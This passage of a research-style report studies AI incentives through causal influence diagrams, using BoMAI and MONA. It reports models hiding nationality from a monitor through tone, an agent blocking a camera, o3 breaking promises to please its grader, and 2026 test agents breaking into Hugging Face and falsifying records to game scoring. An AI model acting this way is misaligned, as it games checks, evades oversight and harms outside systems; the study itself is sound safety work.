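A population of five cooperators shows how selection can do this. If one learner starts to defect, it earns 0.5 at first, which may be enough for the process to copy it. But a defector whose previous move was also a defection earns −0.5 at every step while the cooperators earn 0, so selection favours the cooperators again.

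Krueger and colleagues suspected two causes: the outer process was in effect optimising over a longer time, and it was picking up a correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous move. They tested each separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward of the last $T$ steps, learners cooperated only if $T$ was more than 1, which supports the first explanation.

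To test the second, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defection would earn 0 on average and cooperation −0.5. But a learner usually repeats its last move, so most of its defections follow defections, which earns −0.5, and most of its cooperation follows cooperation, which earns 0. This can make the two moves look about equally good. Ten of 30 learners ended up mostly cooperating, but only after they were started with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a cooperative previous move. Without this kind of start, the learners always came to defect.

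That result makes Cohen's answer about trade between episodes less convincing for trained systems. Unlike BoMAI's planner, a system that learns from correlations in its own history may cooperate with its past and future selves even though nobody gave it a reason to.

The same paper includes a simulated news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people who like what they see use the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also produced faster and larger shifts in users' interests. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so a weak system might have seemed harmless. Some shift was inevitable in this toy model. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase the shift, but it doesn't show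 how large the effect would be in a real service.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although with ten learners and selection at every step they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation.

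BoMAI's definition includes no outer loop, but its owners could easily add one. Suppose that one version of BoMAI works honestly and earns 8 per episode. Because of a programming error, another spends one step of each episode persuading the operator to send in someone more generous next time. It earns 7.2 in the first episode and 9 in each later one. A correct planner would never choose this, since it lowers the first episode's reward from 8 to 7.2. But over ten episodes the honest version earns 80 and the faulty one earns 88.2. Owners who kept whichever version had the higher total would select for influence over the outside world.

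*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a later paper by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes how different training algorithms respond when a person may override or interrupt them. Evolutionary methods take account of every causal link that affects their score, so they learn both to hide their policy and to disable the off-switch. Q-learning does neither, because its update rule assumes that nobody will interfere with the next action. A third algorithm, which learns from the actions that actually take place after any interference, disables the switch but doesn't hide its policy. Experiments in small simulated worlds confirmed these predictions. To predict a trained system's behaviour, an analyst therefore needs both an accurate diagram of the environment and knowledge of which arrows the training method can exploit.

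### Drawing the mechanisms

One way to address these problems is to add more to the diagram. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism node, which represents the rule that determines the variable's value from its parents. For a decision, this rule is the agent's policy. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules would change if another rule changed.

This lets us distinguish a change that agents know about when they choose their policies from one they don't. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, give the example of a helper system that someone has modified to approve everything another system does. The second system may behave quite differently if it has had a chance to adapt to the change. An ordinary diagram doesn't show this difference.

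Kenton and colleagues found such a gap in the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the designers trained the prediction model on past clicks, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the model's predictions, and with them the policy that the recommender learns. With tildes for mechanisms, $H_2$ for the changed opinions, $U$ for the predicted clicks and $D$ for the choice of posts, the hidden path is

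$$\widetilde{H}_2 \to \widetilde{U} \to \widetilde{D}$$

They concluded that the ordinary graphical test is reliable only when decisions' mechanisms are the only ones that can respond to other mechanisms. They listed the 2021 BoMAI paper among the applications this casts doubt on.

BoMAI may not meet the condition, because the operator's way of giving rewards is a mechanism that may well respond to events outside the box. In the cancer example, researchers test a proposal and return better able to judge the next one. If proposals of a certain kind kept failing in the laboratory, operators would learn to give them less reward, and BoMAI would stop making them. Over many episodes, BoMAI's policy would adapt to its effects outside the box, with the operators acting as the critic and BoMAI as the actor.

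This doesn't give BoMAI a reason to escape during any episode. But BoMAI and its owners together steer the outside world towards whatever results lead the owners to give higher rewards. With careful owners, that is the purpose of the design. If the owners instead replaced the operator with a program and kept retraining that program to reward whatever had made the most money, the whole system could pursue profit over a long horizon. The diagram for each episode would still have no path through the outside world.

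### Finding agents by experiment

Designers could also discover the diagram by experiment instead of drawing it from intuition. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

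$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Once it has learned about either change, the mouse should switch to trying to go left, so its policy responds to both mechanisms. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese.

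The method generalises this procedure. Experimenters hold every variable and mechanism fixed except two, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. They identify decisions and utilities from the pattern of responses in further experiments. Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. These include that agents know about each change to a mechanism and respond optimally, and that experimenters can make a variable depend on its parents in any way they like.

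The assumptions fail in some important cases. If a robot and a human share the same utility, the method classes them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision has no path to its own utility, like Jones when he can water only his neighbour's lawn. The simplest version of the method could also need about 100 million comparisons for ten variables and their ten mechanisms, even with only two possible values for each. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient versions are possible.

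The method has two further drawbacks for BoMAI. It finds arrows only among variables that someone has listed, so it can't reveal a physical channel that nobody has thought of. The experimenters would also have to let BoMAI learn about a leak to find out whether it would adapt to one. They could do this in a simulation, but then the result would depend on how well the simulation matched the real room.

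The definition does help explain the results with population-based training. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent by their definition, while the training process that produced it is. Designers analysing a trained system would have to include the training process in the diagram, with whatever horizon it has.

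### A path without a size

Even a complete diagram doesn't show how much an agent would gain by using a path. Suppose BoMAI's room has a flaw, and BoMAI can spend the first of ten steps, for no reward, trying to signal to someone outside. With probability $p$, that person interferes and raises the nine remaining rewards from 0.8 to 1. The expected total is

$$9 \times 0.8 + p \times 9 \times 0.2 = 7.2 + 1.8p$$

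Honest work earns 8, so the attempt is worth making only if $p$ is above about 0.44. But if BoMAI could hide the signal in the wording of an answer that would earn the full reward anyway, it would gain from trying at any $p$ above zero. The graph contains the same path in all these cases.

To set a safety margin, designers would need to know $p$ and how much the agent loses by making an attempt, and the graph shows neither. Carey notes that many safety-relevant aspects of behaviour depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. He advises starting from a safety problem and using graphical criteria where they help, instead of starting from the criteria and looking for applications.

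*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, where the framework gives a yes-or-no answer. It criticises Kenton and colleagues' method because adding mechanism nodes to essentially the same causal model can change the result from no agent to an agent. Its own measure uses no mechanism nodes and depends on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. A high score for a goal outside the box would be a warning sign, but the designers would still have to estimate separately how much BoMAI could gain from a particular flaw in the walls.

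## Do trained AI systems behave as the analysis predicts?

Cohen and colleagues defined BoMAI to maximise the current episode's reward, but nobody defines a language model's goal this way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and any goal the model ends up with is a by-product. Anyone drawing a causal influence diagram for a trained model therefore has to find out what belongs in its utility node.

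### Several goals can earn the same reward

Suppose a developer trains a model in a copy of BoMAI's room and rewards it one episode at a time. Models with very different goals could all earn high rewards:

| The model's goal | Does it have a reason to influence the outside world? |
|---|---|
| High reward in the current episode | No, if BoMAI's other premises hold |
| High reward in this episode and all later ones | Yes, because outside events affect the next operator |
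| Good research proposals | Yes, if "good" includes what happens when someone tests them |
| Some outcome in the outside world, with reward as a way to avoid retraining | Yes, because the goal itself lies outside |

Training on episode reward favours the first goal over the others only when the goals lead to different rewards. Suppose a model also cares about later episodes, and one training episode in 10,000 gives it a chance to trade 0.8 of current reward for more reward later. If it always takes the chance, it loses an average of 0.00008 per episode, which is a very weak signal. A model that recognised training and waited until training ended to make such trades would lose no reward during training.

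Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a simple case of a trained goal going wrong. A game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals had earned the same reward.

BoMAI's choice of world-model raised a similar problem, because episodes without tampering couldn't change the odds between the operator model and the memory model, so the choice depended on the prior. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues in its behavioural selection model that a motivation or habit of reasoning gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it produces gets it selected. The result also depends on how likely the AI was to acquire that motivation or habit in the first place.

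Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a good case for expecting training to produce models that aim at reward. It argues that this goal is simple and needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, whereas a model that cares about the outside world has to work out that earning reward serves its purpose. However, other goals have the same advantages. For example, a model might aim to be the version that its developers keep. It would behave much like a reward-seeker in training, but it would have a reason to influence its developers' decisions after the episode.

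The case against starts from Turner's point that reward can select behaviour without becoming the aim of that behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, language models have also already learned from human text, and often from training meant to give them a certain character. If that character leads to rewarded behaviour, reward puts little pressure on the model to change it.

Developers may also be able to strengthen good traits. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and acceptance of correction to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations of deception, flattery and other behaviour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. This is evidence that rewarding good traits can improve a model's behaviour more broadly, but it doesn't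 show whether the model cares about anything beyond the current episode.

### Which traits does reward spread?

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the frequency of a trait. Here is a simple version for training. Let $z$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the response's reward. If each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to its reward, the trait's frequency changes by

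$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar r}$$

where bars mark averages and the covariance is positive if the trait tends to go with high reward. Suppose half of a model's responses involve thinking about the grader, and these earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.6. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7, so the trait's share rises from 50% to about 57% in one round. It rises by the same amount whether thinking about the grader causes the higher reward or merely accompanies something else that does.

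*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small artificial policy. The policy's reward depended only on a hidden "quality" of each action, not on a separate trait that was correlated with that quality. The trait still became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed couldn't change.

If models that plan far ahead also tend to be more persistent within an episode, rewarding persistence would make long-range planning more common, even though nothing after the episode ever affected a reward.

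Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

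An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why variety might matter, suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes, split evenly across the kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, the model can practice a trick that works on only one of them in 1,000 episodes. If there are 1,000 kinds, it can practice that trick in only ten. Either way, it can practice working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 episodes. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough.

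If the hypothesis is right, general-purpose training pushes models towards the pursuit of reward that BoMAI's analysis assumes. But it need not push them towards a short horizon, because working out what a grader will reward is useful however far ahead a model plans.

A model may also pursue reward in some settings but not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. This is a problem for a design like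 BoMAI's, where a visible grader judges every step.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intent behaves the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell these models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

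The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader and the leadership must be affecting their behaviour, and the direction of the difference shows whose preferences matter more to them. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model might have disbelieved the description or recognised a test.

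The main subjects were versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

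Both rates for the early version were well below its rate before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

The same trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations where the invented preferences concerned trivial style choices, such as using double quotes. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the ordinary version's choices shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for a version trained to cheat.

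These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks its grader rewards, which Turner's objection left in doubt. They don't show that the model is unambitious. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which value reward for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek it to protect some other goal, and their method deliberately counts both. An instrumental reward-seeker could have a reason to escape BoMAI's room, even if it scored as highly on the test as a terminal one.

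The method also doesn't measure how far ahead a model looks. Researchers could perhaps adapt it by making one copy of the model believe that a certain choice loses reward in the current episode but earns more in later ones. If that copy made the choice more often than a copy without the belief, it would probably be giving some weight to later rewards.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in how long it lasted, how varied it was or how easily the model could cheat, and a single failed replication can't show which difference mattered.

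Some newer models also cheat very little. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives figures from the security startup Gray Swan for December 2026, with cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10% for several other companies' models. A low rate may mean that a model has stopped seeking reward, or that it has learned that testers penalise cheating. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a contrast between grader and user as a test, and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded this.

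### Training an agent one step at a time

Developers can't choose a model's goal directly, but they can choose which later events affect its reward in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses this choice to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model combines two or more actions to earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step $i$ to maximise the rewards of that step and all later ones:

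$$r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will turn out to be:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The instantaneous reward $r_i^I$ is what the action earns immediately, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

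Farquhar and colleagues justify the method with a causal influence diagram. They prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. They explain informally that an agent has such an incentive if it would gain by controlling the variable directly. This is closer to value of control than to the instrumental control incentive. Both tests give the same answer for a MONA agent's later states and rewards, because no path runs from them to a reward that counts toward its objective. A MONA agent therefore has no use for a future cheat, just as Mr Jones had no use for healthy grass after selling his house.

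BoMAI plans over a whole episode, a longer horizon than a MONA agent's, so it might win the operator's trust in early steps and exploit it later. A MONA agent in the same room would have no reason to build trust for later use, though it would still gain by misleading the operator within a single step.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and then for the share of them that its code passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 0.95, but code scores 1 on the easy ones and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because it uses the total reward, which is 1.95 for easy tests and 1.55 for thorough ones. Under MONA, only the 0.95 counts when the model writes the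 tests, so the model has no reason to prefer easy ones.

Farquhar and colleagues used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and ran each method ten times from different random starting points. Models given ordinary training wrote easy tests and received high measured rewards, but a separate set of high-quality tests revealed that their code was poor. Models trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code. Both kinds of model tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

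In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Through ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality without the monitor detecting it. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt, then used the tone to decide. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and its penalties from the monitor were below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model achieved roughly the best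 score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect that score.

An accident in one run shows how much a model's earlier habits can matter. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid it, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

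The last environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only if the camera saw the box go in. The agent could use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole. This increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, since the second box is worth 1. Agents that planned far ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

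In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval. With good approval, an agent that planned only one step ahead did the task properly. As they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to succeed, but even with large errors it did well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

### What MONA costs and where it stops working

MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when outcomes are let in, using the loan environment. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision after each rewritten application, and used the result as the approval. The agent being trained could no longer cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of its writing. Making the reward depend on the outcome again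 was enough to bring the cheating back. For the same reason, BoMAI's operator has to give the reward before anyone tests the proposal in a laboratory.

The drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. MONA is most useful when measured outcomes are unreliable, as in the programming environment, where the model with the lower measured reward wrote the better code. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought the risks were still limited and suggested better monitoring first.

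MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that contains the expected answers to the tests. MONA removes only the incentives created by the training it is applied to, so a model that has already acquired a long-term goal elsewhere may still carry out a plan over many steps. The experiments therefore support a fairly narrow version of the incentive analysis. The models didn't learn a cheat when training had no way to reward it, but this doesn't show that their goals were limited to the current step.

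### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

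Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. The evaluation's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. The agents discovered this problem themselves and began looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal answers. Many were already convinced that their task had no legitimate answer.

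The agents' incentive to gain this information depended on an incentive to control the score. Knowing how the scorer worked was valuable because they still had decisions to make and planned to use the knowledge to get a pass they hadn't earned. The break-in could change what they knew, so a directed path ran from the break-in, through their knowledge and their later attempts to cheat, to the score. By the graphical test, this path allows an instrumental control incentive on their own knowledge. Value of information alone would explain why they would have welcomed the facts, but not why they broke in to get them.

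The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check whether they had reached their result by the permitted route, and they put a lot of work into making their records look legitimate. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, and METR's understanding is that a dishonest result the agents already had would have passed. An analyst with a correct diagram of the scoring would have concluded that they had nothing to gain from the attack. As with BoMAI and the memory model, the agents' behaviour depended on the diagram they believed was correct.

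Some of this behaviour doesn't fit an agent that maximises its own score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Some arranged for information about the scoring to reach the group after their own runs had ended. Many of the volunteers thought their score was already beyond saving, so they risked little by volunteering, but doing so still wouldn't have benefited an agent that cared only about its own score. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might have come from training in collaboration, but METR didn't investigate that possibility.

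Most of the conditions that BoMAI's safety argument relies on were therefore missing:

| BoMAI's condition | The July 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises only its own reward for the current episode | Some agents took risks with their own tasks to help others |
| Nothing crosses the walls during an episode | Agents communicated with one another and reached outside systems while they worked |
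| The rewards are final before the agent can affect the outside world | Agents attacked outside systems before they had a final score |
| Nobody can alter the record of reward afterwards | Agents tried to falsify the records that they thought would determine their score |
| The agent's beliefs about reward match the diagram | Agents believed in a check that didn't exist |

The incident is an example of capable agents using an outside route to influence their evaluation, when the designers had meant to close such routes. An incident like this can't test the theorem about missing paths, because the theorem rules out an incentive only when the diagram contains no path. These agents had a path to their score through the outside world, or at least believed they did, so perfect behavior would have been compatible with the theorem too.

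The evidence about motives is also limited. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR expects that some errors remain. It also had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

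Finding the cause would take controlled experiments. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and, ideally, to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Investigators could also vary the evaluation by giving some agents solvable tasks, telling others exactly how the scorer works, and putting others in an environment with no way out. If only the last group stopped trying to get out, those agents would probably still have a reason to escape but lack the opportunity.
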